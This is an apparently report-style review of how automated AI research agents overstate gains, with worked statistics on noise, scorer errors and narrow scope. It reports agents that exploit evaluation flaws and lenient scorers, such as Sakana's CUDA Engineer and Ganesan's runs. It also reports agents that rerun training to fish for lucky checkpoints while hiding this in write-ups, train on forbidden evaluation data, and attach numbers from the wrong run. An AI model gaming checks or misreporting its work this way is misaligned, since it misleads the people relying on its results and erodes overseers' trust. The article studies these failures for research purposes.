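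OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows logically. Readers therefore don't have to trust the model or know how many failed proofs came before this one. The computer can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. When OpenAI released Lean proofs for ten other open problems in August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that such proofs don't guarantee that the results establish what they assert. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended theorem in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026). He found it correct, with a slightly weaker time bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

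The result also has an independent replication. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its own algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. That proof also has a Lean version, and within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. Understanding a proof can take longer than checking it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

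Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (7 October 2026) that OpenAI's AI had solved under 10% of the open problems given to it. An earlier OpenAI release had resolved 372 open problems, so if both figures count problems in the same way, the AI had attempted more than 3,700. A few hundred successes among that many noisy comparisons could all be luck, but a proof is not weakened by failures on other problems.

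Unreported failures affect claims about cost and ability. OpenAI said each of the ten solutions in August had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If there were 90, the average cost per solution was about $20,000, although the ten proofs would be just as good.

Showing that a checkable solution sets a record also requires knowing the current record. In one of Ganesan's fully automated runs, an agent chose to look for a large error-correcting code and gave the record as 215 codewords. A second agent, which audited the task before the search began, found that a code with 223 was already public. Without the audit, the system could have rediscovered a public code and reported it as a record, and a checker would still have correctly confirmed that the code was valid.

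### Wrong answers, delivered quickly

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write faster programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts tried and failed to verify the speedups. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

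Sakana reported speedups of up to 381 times, but the median across 250 operations was 1.34. A search that ranks programs by speed will put any program that skips the work near the top, so the largest speedups most need checking. Timing such a program again won't reveal the problem, because it does finish that quickly.

KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, tests language models on the same kind of programming. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways models have passed the benchmark's correctness checks without doing the task. Some programs call an existing library instead of doing the work in new code. Some contain new code but never run it, and others do nothing. A program that calls a library may still give the right answer, in which case the only false claim is that the model wrote something faster.

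The lab also gives guidance on checking whether a claimed speed makes sense. One way is to compare it with the hardware's limits. If a program has to read 2 gigabytes of data and the chip can move 2,000 gigabytes per second, the program needs at least a millisecond. If the agent reports a tenth of a millisecond, the program can't have read all the data in that time.

Correctness tests matter a great deal for large gains because a bug can look like a speedup. Suppose one attempt in 100 produces a real tenfold speedup, and two in 100 contain a bug that looks like one. Then only a third of the apparent tenfold speedups are real, however many attempts the agent makes. A test that catches 95% of the bugs and passes every correct program raises that share to 91%.

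The number of bugs a test catches depends on its inputs. If a bug affects 5% of inputs, a test on ten random inputs will miss it 60% of the time, and a test on a hundred will miss it 0.6% of the time. Even a hundred random inputs may not include rare cases such as an empty file or two equal values. Code that skips rare cases often runs faster, so an agent that keeps the fastest version that passes the tests will tend to favour versions that fail on untested inputs.

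Ganesan describes four incidents in which agents exploited a lenient scorer, usually within one round of the search:

- An agent had to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. It moved some of the network's numbers to where the scorer did not count them and "reached" one parameter, when the true count was five.
- A partial-credit rule gave an unconfirmed answer to a problem in quantum error correction a higher score than a confirmed one.
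- In a search for planets, agents submitted instrument glitches and about 90 pairs of eclipsing stars, which the scorer accepted.
- After Ganesan tightened the rules of the planet search, an agent submitted 279 weak signals of the types that the new scorer still accepted too easily.

Across Ganesan's fourteen main problems, 39 of 104 recorded runs beat their starting solution. Eight of those 39, about a fifth, owed some or all of their gain to loopholes in the scorer that he later fixed, even though the agents could not edit the scorer. In two of the four incidents, the agents had mentioned the loophole in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

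Scorers can be wrong without anyone exploiting them, and the error can hide a real gain. In another automated run, an agent was looking for a sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts a list) with fewer comparisons than the record, but the agent that set up the task had written the score range backwards. A better network would have received a lower score, and the system would not have reported it. The automated checks all missed the error. It didn't affect the outcome, because the agents didn't find a better network.

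### A different job, timed as if it were the same

Sometimes every output in the test is right, but the new program does less than the old one. Suppose a route planner runs for ten minutes on a map of 200 cities. It finds the shortest tour after three seconds and spends the rest of the time proving that no shorter one exists. An agent writes a program that finds the same tour in two seconds and stops. The outputs match, so the agent reports a 300-fold speedup, but the new program is only 1.5 times faster at finding the tour. On other maps it may return a tour that is 3% too long, without any warning.

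Many users only want a good tour, so they would be happy with the two-second program. The agent should then describe the program as a fast approximate method, and compare it with other approximate methods rather than with one that guarantees the best answer.

Similar substitutions can occur in other fields. A program that searches for patterns in data can save time by returning the hundred most common patterns instead of all of them. A simulation can use fewer digits of precision and still look the same in a plot, while its errors build up over a long run. A new program can also depend on something that happens to be true in the tests. Ganesan's low-energy circuit requires the surrounding system to load each block of weights in exactly eight steps. The test system always does so, but he notes that another one might not.

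An agent can also move work out of the part it times. Suppose an old program answers each query in 10 seconds, while a new one spends 50 seconds building an index and then answers each query in 0.1 seconds. If the timer starts after the index is built, the new program looks 100 times faster. With the index included, it is about five times slower for a single query and takes less total time only from the sixth query onwards. A similar error can occur with graphics chips, because the main program can send work to the chip and continue running before the chip has finished. A timer in the main program may then record only the time taken to send the work.

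Rewriting slow Python code in C++ can produce a speedup without a better algorithm, just as running it on a newer computer can. The user still gets the full benefit of the faster code.

### Speedups confined to one size

Suppose the old program takes n² microseconds on an input of size n, and the new one takes 1,000 · n.

| Input size (n) | Old program | New program | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 |
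| 1,000 | 1 second | 1 second | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 17 minutes | 1,000 |

An agent could truthfully report a thousandfold speedup or a tenfold slowdown for the same pair of programs, depending on the input size. A single figure is of little use unless the reader's inputs are about the same size as the ones timed. Timings at three or four sizes would show how the speedup changes.

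The new 3-SAT algorithm is an extreme example. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the version with the best time bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store an input on which the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind practical 3-SAT solvers. The algorithm also doesn't speed up some related problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

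The theorem still holds, because it is about what happens as n grows without limit. It refutes a hypothesis that computer scientists had used for decades to argue that other problems are hard. But someone who read "faster algorithm for 3-SAT" and expected faster software would be wrong, even though the proof is correct and involves no noise.

Ganesan's largest gain on a standard benchmark was in quantum compiling. Quantum compilers have to add extra gates to a circuit to fit it onto a real chip, and the agents cut the total number of added gates for 26 circuits from 68,559 to 12,087. Ganesan replayed every circuit to confirm the count. But the new programs needed between minutes and an hour of computing per circuit, while the standard ones need seconds to minutes, and Ganesan acknowledges that this is not a fair comparison of algorithms.

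### Telling noise, error and narrow scope apart

Which check should come first depends on how large the gain is relative to the noise. Suppose an agent tries twenty versions of a program, none better than the old one, and measures the old one once. If all the measurements have independent, normally distributed noise, the best version will appear to win by more than four standard deviations only about 3% of the time. So after twenty runs, a gain below about four standard deviations may well be luck. For a running time that varies by 5%, that threshold is a 20% saving, or a 1.25-times speedup.

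| Main threat | Claims at risk | Would repeating the same test expose it? | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gains below about four standard deviations | Yes | Fresh measurements of both programs |
| Error | Gains of any size, and especially very large ones | No | Outputs on many new inputs, with the whole job inside the timer |
| Narrow scope | Any gain shown on one dataset, metric or input size | No | Other datasets, metrics and sizes |

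A claimed speedup of 1.1 times needs all three checks, while a thousandfold speedup needs only the last two. If a theorem has a machine-checked proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, and after that only its scope remains to be checked.

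## The overstatement measured in automated searches

In 2026, several research groups remeasured the winners of automated searches on new data or with new seeds. In some searches the whole reported gain disappeared, and in others nearly all of it remained.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang gave a language model a task and a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model received the current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, and wrote four new instructions. The best of the four replaced the current one if it scored higher on the selection set. Each search ran for 20 rounds, so it scored about 80 new instructions on the same selection set.

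The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). After some exploratory searches but before the main runs, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses and a plan for testing them. The main study had four combinations of model and task, with eight seeds each. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set made the comparisons more accurate without giving the model extra information.

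The table shows average results in percentage points. The last two columns show how far the final instruction's score on the selection set exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out items.

| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess score, 16 items | Excess score, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
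| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 items, the excess was 13 to 20 points. Each item was worth 6.25 points, so two or three lucky answers were enough to produce an excess of that size. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

On Banking77, the score on the 16 items used for selection rose by 12.5 points during the search, while held-out accuracy fell slightly. On TREC, the same procedure produced a real gain of about 14 points. Both logs would show repeated accepted improvements, so a reader who saw only the selection scores couldn't tell which search had worked.

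Harmful rewrites were still accepted when the selection set was larger, but they tended to lower accuracy by less. Of the 69 rewrites accepted with 16 items, 19 lowered held-out accuracy, 13 of them by at least 1.8 points. Of the 150 accepted with 256 items, 49 lowered it, 17 of them by at least 1.8 points. A difference below 1.8 points is within one standard error of zero even on 600 items.

These searches also test the formula for the winner's curse, which applies only to changes accepted in the first round, before the search reuses the selection set. With 16 items, the predicted average overstatement for those changes was 9.0 points and the measured average was 9.1. With 64 items, the prediction was 3.8 and the measured average was 3.2. The predictions were further off for single settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, the formula predicted 7.0 points, but the measured overstatement was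 12.9, based on only four accepted changes. The formula therefore predicts the average over many searches well but is too inaccurate to correct a single claim.

After the first round, each accepted change overstated its gain by less than the formula predicts. With 16 items, the overstatement was 5.2 points instead of 9.7. This fits lock-in, but the errors still accumulated. The current instruction's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points more than the starting instruction's in the first three rounds, and by 13.6 points more in the second half of the search.

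Several of the hypotheses failed or held only in part. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions. This happened on TREC but not on GSM8K, where no version of the search gained more than 3.1 points. They also expected 16-item searches to make the small model worse at Banking77, because it had lost 5.4 points on average over three exploratory seeds. With eight new seeds, it lost 0.6 points, and half the seeds showed no loss. The other two hypotheses were that stricter rules for accepting a change would lead to better final instructions, but none of the tested rules did better than keeping whatever scored higher.

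### Starting from something good

Unlike most published algorithms, a one-sentence instruction is easy to improve. Hu and Tang therefore also ran searches that started from a competent instruction, which a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had written in an earlier search.

With 16 items and the four planned seeds, the selection score rose by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and changed by 0.0 on Banking77. With 256 items, the selection score rose by 5.4 points on TREC and 3.3 on Banking77, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8.

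Hu and Tang then added four more seeds. Across all eight seeds, the 16-item searches appeared to gain 14.8 and 11.7 points, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. They treat the combined significance tests as exploratory because they decided to add seeds after seeing the first results, but the results from the two sets of seeds agree closely.

The real gains were small because few rewrites were much better than the competent instruction. On TREC, only 5% of rewrites improved on it, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 14 points. On Banking77, 45% improved on it, but only 5% raised accuracy by more than two points. As a method gets better, luck doesn't shrink the way real gains do, so it makes up a larger share of the reported gain when the baseline is strong. The same applies to an agent that starts from a well-tuned published method and compares accuracy on a small dataset.

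We can't assume that the errors in Suwannik's experiments are the same size. Hu and Tang tested only instructions, with models of up to 27 billion parameters, and say that they did not examine agentic or code tasks. Versions of a program may differ more in quality than versions of an instruction do, in which case more of the winner's lead would be real. But training a model with a random seed adds noise that Hu and Tang's deterministic scoring rules did not have.

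### Two prompt optimizers

Researchers also use ready-made software, such as GEPA and MIPROv2, to improve instructions. GEPA has a language model reflect on failures and builds up a pool of new instructions. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed list of candidate instructions, then searches among them. Both return the candidate with the best score on a validation set, which serves as the selection set. Hu and Tang ran each program with five seeds and scored the returned instructions on the same 600 held-out items.

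| Optimizer | Task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, simple start | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, simple start | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, simple start | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, strong start | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
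| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so these figures don't undermine its published gains. They show what someone would believe if they saw only the validation scores the software uses to choose among candidates.

GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 items as with 256, because scoring on fewer items left room for more search. In longer runs on TREC, each with 2,250 scored answers, GEPA collected 91 instructions with 16 items and only nine with 256. The real gain was about 19 points either way, but the reported gain was 45.0 points with 16 items and 17.0 with 256. A score can therefore be good enough to guide a search and still be nearly useless as evidence of how well the search went. MIPROv2, by contrast, chose from practically the same instructions in both cases, and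 on TREC it chose better with the larger set.

The formula underestimated GEPA's larger errors, which were 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size. GEPA had already used the validation set to build its pool, so the winner had gone through more than one round of selection on the same items. The scaffolds that Gideoni and colleagues selected on 30 competition questions seem to have lost accuracy for a similar reason.

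### Retraining the winner

In Hu and Tang's study, the luck came from which items were in the selection set. A neural network can also get a lucky score from its random starting values, and testing for that requires training it again.

Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models*, did this for a network that solves a wave equation. Two quantities in the true solution stay constant over time, so any drift in them in the network's solution is an error. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed changes to how the network handles its inputs and outputs, while the rest of the network stayed fixed. The search continued until 50 versions had run successfully, and each version was trained only once because training took tens of minutes.

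Moloshnikov and colleagues then took two of the winning versions, the one with the lowest drift in the search and the one that satisfied the wave equation most closely. They trained both and the original network ten more times and measured the drift.

| Network | Drift in the search | Average of ten retrainings | Range of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.5% | 16.5% | 12.9 to 19.4% |
| Chosen for lowest drift | 0.066% | 0.160% | 0.076 to 0.331% |
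| Chosen for closest fit to the equation | 0.140% | 0.142% | 0.054 to 0.241% |

The version chosen for its low drift did not do as well in any of ten retrainings, and its average drift across them was 2.4 times the figure from the search. The version chosen for its fit to the equation had a typical drift in the search, as expected for a score it wasn't picked on. Moloshnikov and colleagues call this a selection effect. One network is weak evidence, since even an unselected result would beat all ten of its repeats one time in 11. Moloshnikov and colleagues couldn't check whether the second version's fit had also been lucky, because the retraining data did not include that measure.

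The original network was unlucky in the search, where it drifted more than in any of its ten retrainings. Its bad luck and the winner's good luck both made the improvement look larger. Drift appeared to fall by a factor of 325 in the search, but the averages give a factor of 103. The winner's good luck accounts for most of the difference, and the original network's bad luck accounts for a factor of 1.3.

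A 103-fold improvement is still enormous, and the paper's abstract gives both the average and the best result. But the same luck could change the conclusion in a comparison with a stronger baseline. An earlier network designed by people had a drift of 0.099%. The agent's best version had a lower drift in the search, but both retrained versions have a higher average drift. The figure for the human design comes from a single stored solution and may also have been lucky, so only repeated training of all three would show which is best.

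Gains of a few points can disappear in repeat runs. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of a self-improving system for detecting medical deepfakes, the best configuration scored 87.0 in its first run, then 76.5 and 74.5 with fresh learning streams. The average of 79.3 is no better than the control, which did no learning. Even that average is too high, because it includes the score that made the configuration look best. The two fresh runs average 75.5, about four points below the control.

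A second configuration scored 86.5 and 81.5, and *MedForge-RSI* counts its average of 84.0 as a genuine gain of 4.5 points over the control. If 86.5 was the original result, the single rerun beat the control by only about two points.

Changing the random seed can also reverse the direction of an effect. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compared ways of training a language model on its own answers. With one seed, a method based on majority voting taught the model to solve 20 new problems and made it fail 11 it had solved before. With two other seeds, it gained 19 and 18 problems but lost 29 and 24. Another method, STaR, gained more problems than it lost with all three seeds, so repeating the runs confirmed its gain.

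### Many identical runs of a coding agent

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied coding agents, which Hu and Tang did not. They gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve its training code. Each run allowed 40 experiments. The agents could train on 100,000 flights from 2005 and compare versions on 100,000 from 2006. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then scored the program each run delivered on a million other 2006 flights that no agent had seen.

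The score is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the starting program scored 0.7148. In the main part of the study, each of three agents ran 52 times with each of two language models. Ten runs broke the rules, and the other 302 all produced programs that beat the starting program on the hidden flights, the weakest by only 0.0007. In those 302 runs, an agent's report that it had improved this baseline would always have been true.

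The gain varied between runs of the same agent with the same model, with a standard deviation of about 0.011. That is more than the difference between the average gains of the best and worst agent-model pairings. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings that used the same language model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker pairing had the higher average in 28 to 44% of the possible draws. Suwannik reports one session per paper, so a second session could have produced a noticeably different gain even if both gains were real.

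Selecting runs by their scores on the 2006 flights caused little trouble within that year. The evaluation and hidden scores ranked the runs of a pairing almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Picking the best of three runs by evaluation score raised the typical hidden score by 0.0081, nearly as much as picking by hidden score did. With 100,000 flights for comparison, most of the differences between programs were real, so taking the best of several attempts was a good way to get a better program. The evaluation scores may still have been slightly too high, because the agents could use the evaluation flights to decide when to stop training.

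In 2025, Toledo and colleagues reported a gap between validation and test scores on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions for agents. Later work attributed the gap to evaluation noise. Another possible explanation is that the agents' programs had overfitted the validation data. Either can make a reported score too high, but repeated scoring reduces only the noise. The flight study fits the noise explanation in one respect, since 40 experiments per run did little harm when the evaluation set was large.

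Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the delivered programs, including those from a later set of runs with a larger language model, and tested them on a million flights from a different year, 2007. The average gain over the starting program fell by two thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092. Of the 446 programs that had followed the rules, 33 did worse than the starting program on this data. The benefit of picking the best of three runs fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022.

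The starting program scored slightly higher on 2007 than on 2006, so the later year was not harder to predict. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not test why the gains shrank. The agents may have chosen settings that suited one year's delay patterns. Testing on the million hidden flights from 2006 had not exposed the problem, whatever its cause.

### Rule-breaking at the top of the ranking

Ten of the 312 runs (3%) broke the rules, and they include the seven highest scores. Five added the labelled evaluation flights to their training data and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five computed features from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict one by one. The best program that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

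None of these programs had seen the hidden flights, so the high scores are accurate measurements. The programs trained on the evaluation flights probably predicted better, since they had extra data from the same year as the hidden set, and they kept a clear lead on the 2007 flights. But the task did not allow training on the evaluation flights, so their lead is weak evidence about the quality of the agent's changes to the method.

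Someone who ran an agent many times and kept the highest-scoring program would therefore very likely pick one that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend checking every attempt against the rules before comparing any scores. This check matters more as the number of attempts grows, because the top-scoring run is then more likely to have broken a rule.

### Searches whose gains carried over

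Some searches with noisy scores have found improvements that held up on entirely different tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites a research agent's code. Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's grade on the tasks used for selection rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years got 0.749.

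Because the search had used this grade to choose among the rewrites, Srikanth and colleagues also tested the results on four other benchmarks. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four and matched or beat the human-engineered one. One benchmark involved improving a weather-forecasting program, which resembled none of the selection tasks. On it, the agents from the middle and end of the search reached nearly the same gain with each of three seeds.

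The later rewrites helped less consistently. An agent from the middle of the search did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, MLE-bench and weather forecasting. Srikanth and colleagues say such differences are to be expected when a search combines many kinds of task into one grade. They also warn that noise can lead the system to accept a false improvement, which then becomes the starting point for all later rewrites. The agents tested on the other benchmarks came from the run that had accepted seven rewrites. Two further runs accepted only two and four, so a typical run may achieve less.

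One of the accepted rewrites was supposed to guard against the winner's curse by lowering each candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs and found that it never changed the agent's choice, because the penalty left the candidates in the same order.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported another success with autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a model and keeps the edits that improve the model's validation score. The agent made about 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy found that those changes also worked on a larger model, where they shortened training time by 11%.

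The count of 20 out of 700 is weak evidence by itself. If none of the changes did anything, and each had a 3% chance of appearing to help, about 21 would have passed. The result on the larger model is much better evidence, because lucky scores on the small model would not make the larger one train faster. Its strength depends on how much the larger model's training time varies between repeats. The 11% is the combined effect of all the changes, so a few may account for most of it and others may do nothing.

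## What agents leave out of their reports or get wrong

Karpathy gave both the number of changes his agent had tried and the number it had kept, so readers could work out how many might have passed by luck. Agents' own reports often lack such a count. They can also contain a number from the wrong run, describe work that the agent didn't do, or present noise as progress. These four faults need different checks. For example, a complete list of runs would reveal missing trials, but not a score copied from the wrong line.

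### Trials left out

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write a paper about the results. Newer agents may behave differently. Luo and colleagues invented a task to make sure that it was not in the underlying models' training data. A program had to learn a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others.

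The researchers tested which scores a system uses to choose which of its attempts to report. From each project's logs, they took five attempts that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data, and had the system choose one. They then reversed the test scores by hand, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and had the system choose again. They ran 200 trials under each condition.

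| Rank on training and validation data | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

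AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the attempt that did worst in training to choosing it in 49% of trials. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but much less. A system that ignored the test scores would have made about the same choices both times. A careful researcher would have been suspicious of an attempt that did worst in training and best on the test.

When a system chooses a program by its test score, the test set becomes a selection set, and the reported score is subject to the winner's curse. The system's paper then presents that score as if it came from held-out data. Luo and colleagues measured which scores guided the choice but did not measure how much the choice inflated the result. The inflation would be small on their test set of 10,000 items. If five programs all had a true accuracy of 80%, luck in the test items would raise the best score by about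 half a percentage point on average. With 100 items, it would raise the best score by between four and five percentage points.

Newer agents have gone further and created extra chances for a lucky score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. The method had to beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared the results with those of a recent human-invented method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method.

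Both agents struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its own write-up. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was intentional cheating rather than confusion or incoherent behaviour.

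*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) notes that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset. This inflates the average score more than choosing one run for all the datasets does. Suppose an agent runs the same method ten times on four datasets, and every score has independent noise with a standard deviation of one point. If the agent reports the run with the best average, that average will be about 0.8 points too high. If it reports the best score for each dataset, the average will be about 1.5 points too high, and there may be no single trained model that achieved all four scores.

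After Epoch set the reruns aside, little of the reported progress remained. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from the human method, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, the part of its method that followed the rules achieved 15% of that gain. InnovationEval shows that capable agents can hide a search that they described frankly in their own working notes, but it so far covers only one research problem, so it can't show how often this happens.

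Owen and Bye also found that the write-ups overstated how new the methods were. The agents barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by adapting part of the human method, which was probably in its training data. It did not mention where the idea came from.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence of this behaviour. It used a language model to search the logs of 119 existing agent runs for broken rules and other faults. Most of the runs came from a benchmark in which an agent has ten hours to improve a small language model. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rarely broke a rule on that benchmark. In three of the four cases where they did, they reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the highest score. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 broke rules more often, and 22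 of their 24 violations involved writing training data from test questions.

### Easy datasets, but no preference for flattering metrics

A system can also leave out trials by evaluating its method only where good scores come easily and never running the rest. Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled them, and asked each system to choose four. When AI Scientist v2 had no other information, 18% of its choices came from the easiest of five tiers, close to the 20% expected by chance. When it also saw the best earlier score on each dataset, the share rose to 47%. These figures cover only the research plans that named datasets, about a third of the system's total.

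The easiest datasets had the highest earlier scores, so they left the least room for a new record. AI Scientist v2 seems to have chosen datasets for their high scores rather than for weak baselines. That choice can make a new method look accurate in general without making it look better than its rivals. Suwannik instead told Claude Code to find a target where it could clearly improve on the published result.

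Agent Laboratory did not choose datasets by difficulty. In 82% of the runs in which it chose any, it took the first four on the list.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether agents choose the metric that makes their results look better. They defined two equally reasonable accuracy measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They mislabelled part of the test data so that one measure came out lower. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs.

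AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures, but in 16 of 40 runs it replaced both with others. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately picked the measure that made its results look better. Arbitrary choices can still mislead the reader of a particular paper, but over many papers they should raise reported results about as often as they lower them.

### Noise read as progress

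An agent doesn't have to hide anything to report a false gain. It can misread its own experiments and then describe them sincerely.

Shi and colleagues measured how often this happens on two tasks, the nanoGPT speedrun (in which an agent tries to train a small language model in record time) and computer chip design. The logs for both tasks record the actual result of each experiment. The researchers used a language model to find what the agent had concluded from each result, then checked whether the result had beaten the best one so far in that run.

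| What the agent concluded | Speedrun: beat the best so far | Chip design: beat the best so far | Speedrun: a later experiment built on it | Chip design: a later experiment built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No conclusion stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, a result that an agent called an improvement was 16 times as likely to be a real improvement as a result it dismissed, but about five in six of the improvements agents claimed were not real. On chip design, the agents' conclusions were nearly worthless, because the results they called improvements beat the previous best no more often than the results they said nothing about.

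The cause on the speedrun was noise. Running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most changes to the configuration did. An agent that compares single runs under these conditions will see many false improvements and then build on them. Of the 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) started from a false improvement.

These percentages don't measure how many final reports were false. An agent may call a result an improvement because it beat the starting program or the previous attempt, even if it didn't beat the best so far. It can also discover its mistake later and drop the claim. Suwannik's agent had less chance to do so because it had instructions to stop at the first result that beat the published figure, so its conclusion about one experiment became its final claim.

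### Numbers from the wrong run

An agent can also attach a real number to the wrong experiment in its report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined whether agents had invented or misplaced the unsupported numbers in papers from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers on 15 open problems in physics, chemistry and related fields. A language-model judge had found that only 21 of the 135 papers met its standards of integrity.

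One study sampled numbers from 18 papers and looked for the source of each in the agent's own result files. Of the 211 numbers that were results, rather than settings or other values, 158 had a proper source and 53 did not. The sample contained too many numbers that were easy to trace, so 53 in 211 understates the problem. The study's weighted figures imply that between a quarter and a third of the results in such papers lack support.

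Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files, but as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. After weighting, these misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. The other six had no source in the files, but this doesn't prove that an agent invented them, since it may have quoted them from earlier papers or calculated them without saving the result.

The misplaced numbers came from several kinds of mix-up:

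- One paper gave the average error of a new method as 0.045, but that number was a standard deviation from a different experiment.
- Another credited a proposed method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline.
- In a third, the agent reported the result of one seed as the average over three seeds.
- In a fourth, the only match for a reported cost multiplier of 1.57 was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

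Reporting one seed as an average hides how much results vary between seeds, and crediting the new method with the baseline's result makes any comparison between them meaningless. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted these errors but did not test whether they tended to exaggerate gains or understate them. Random errors would exaggerate some gains and understate others, but they could still inflate published gains overall if agents or people recheck disappointing numbers more readily than pleasing ones.

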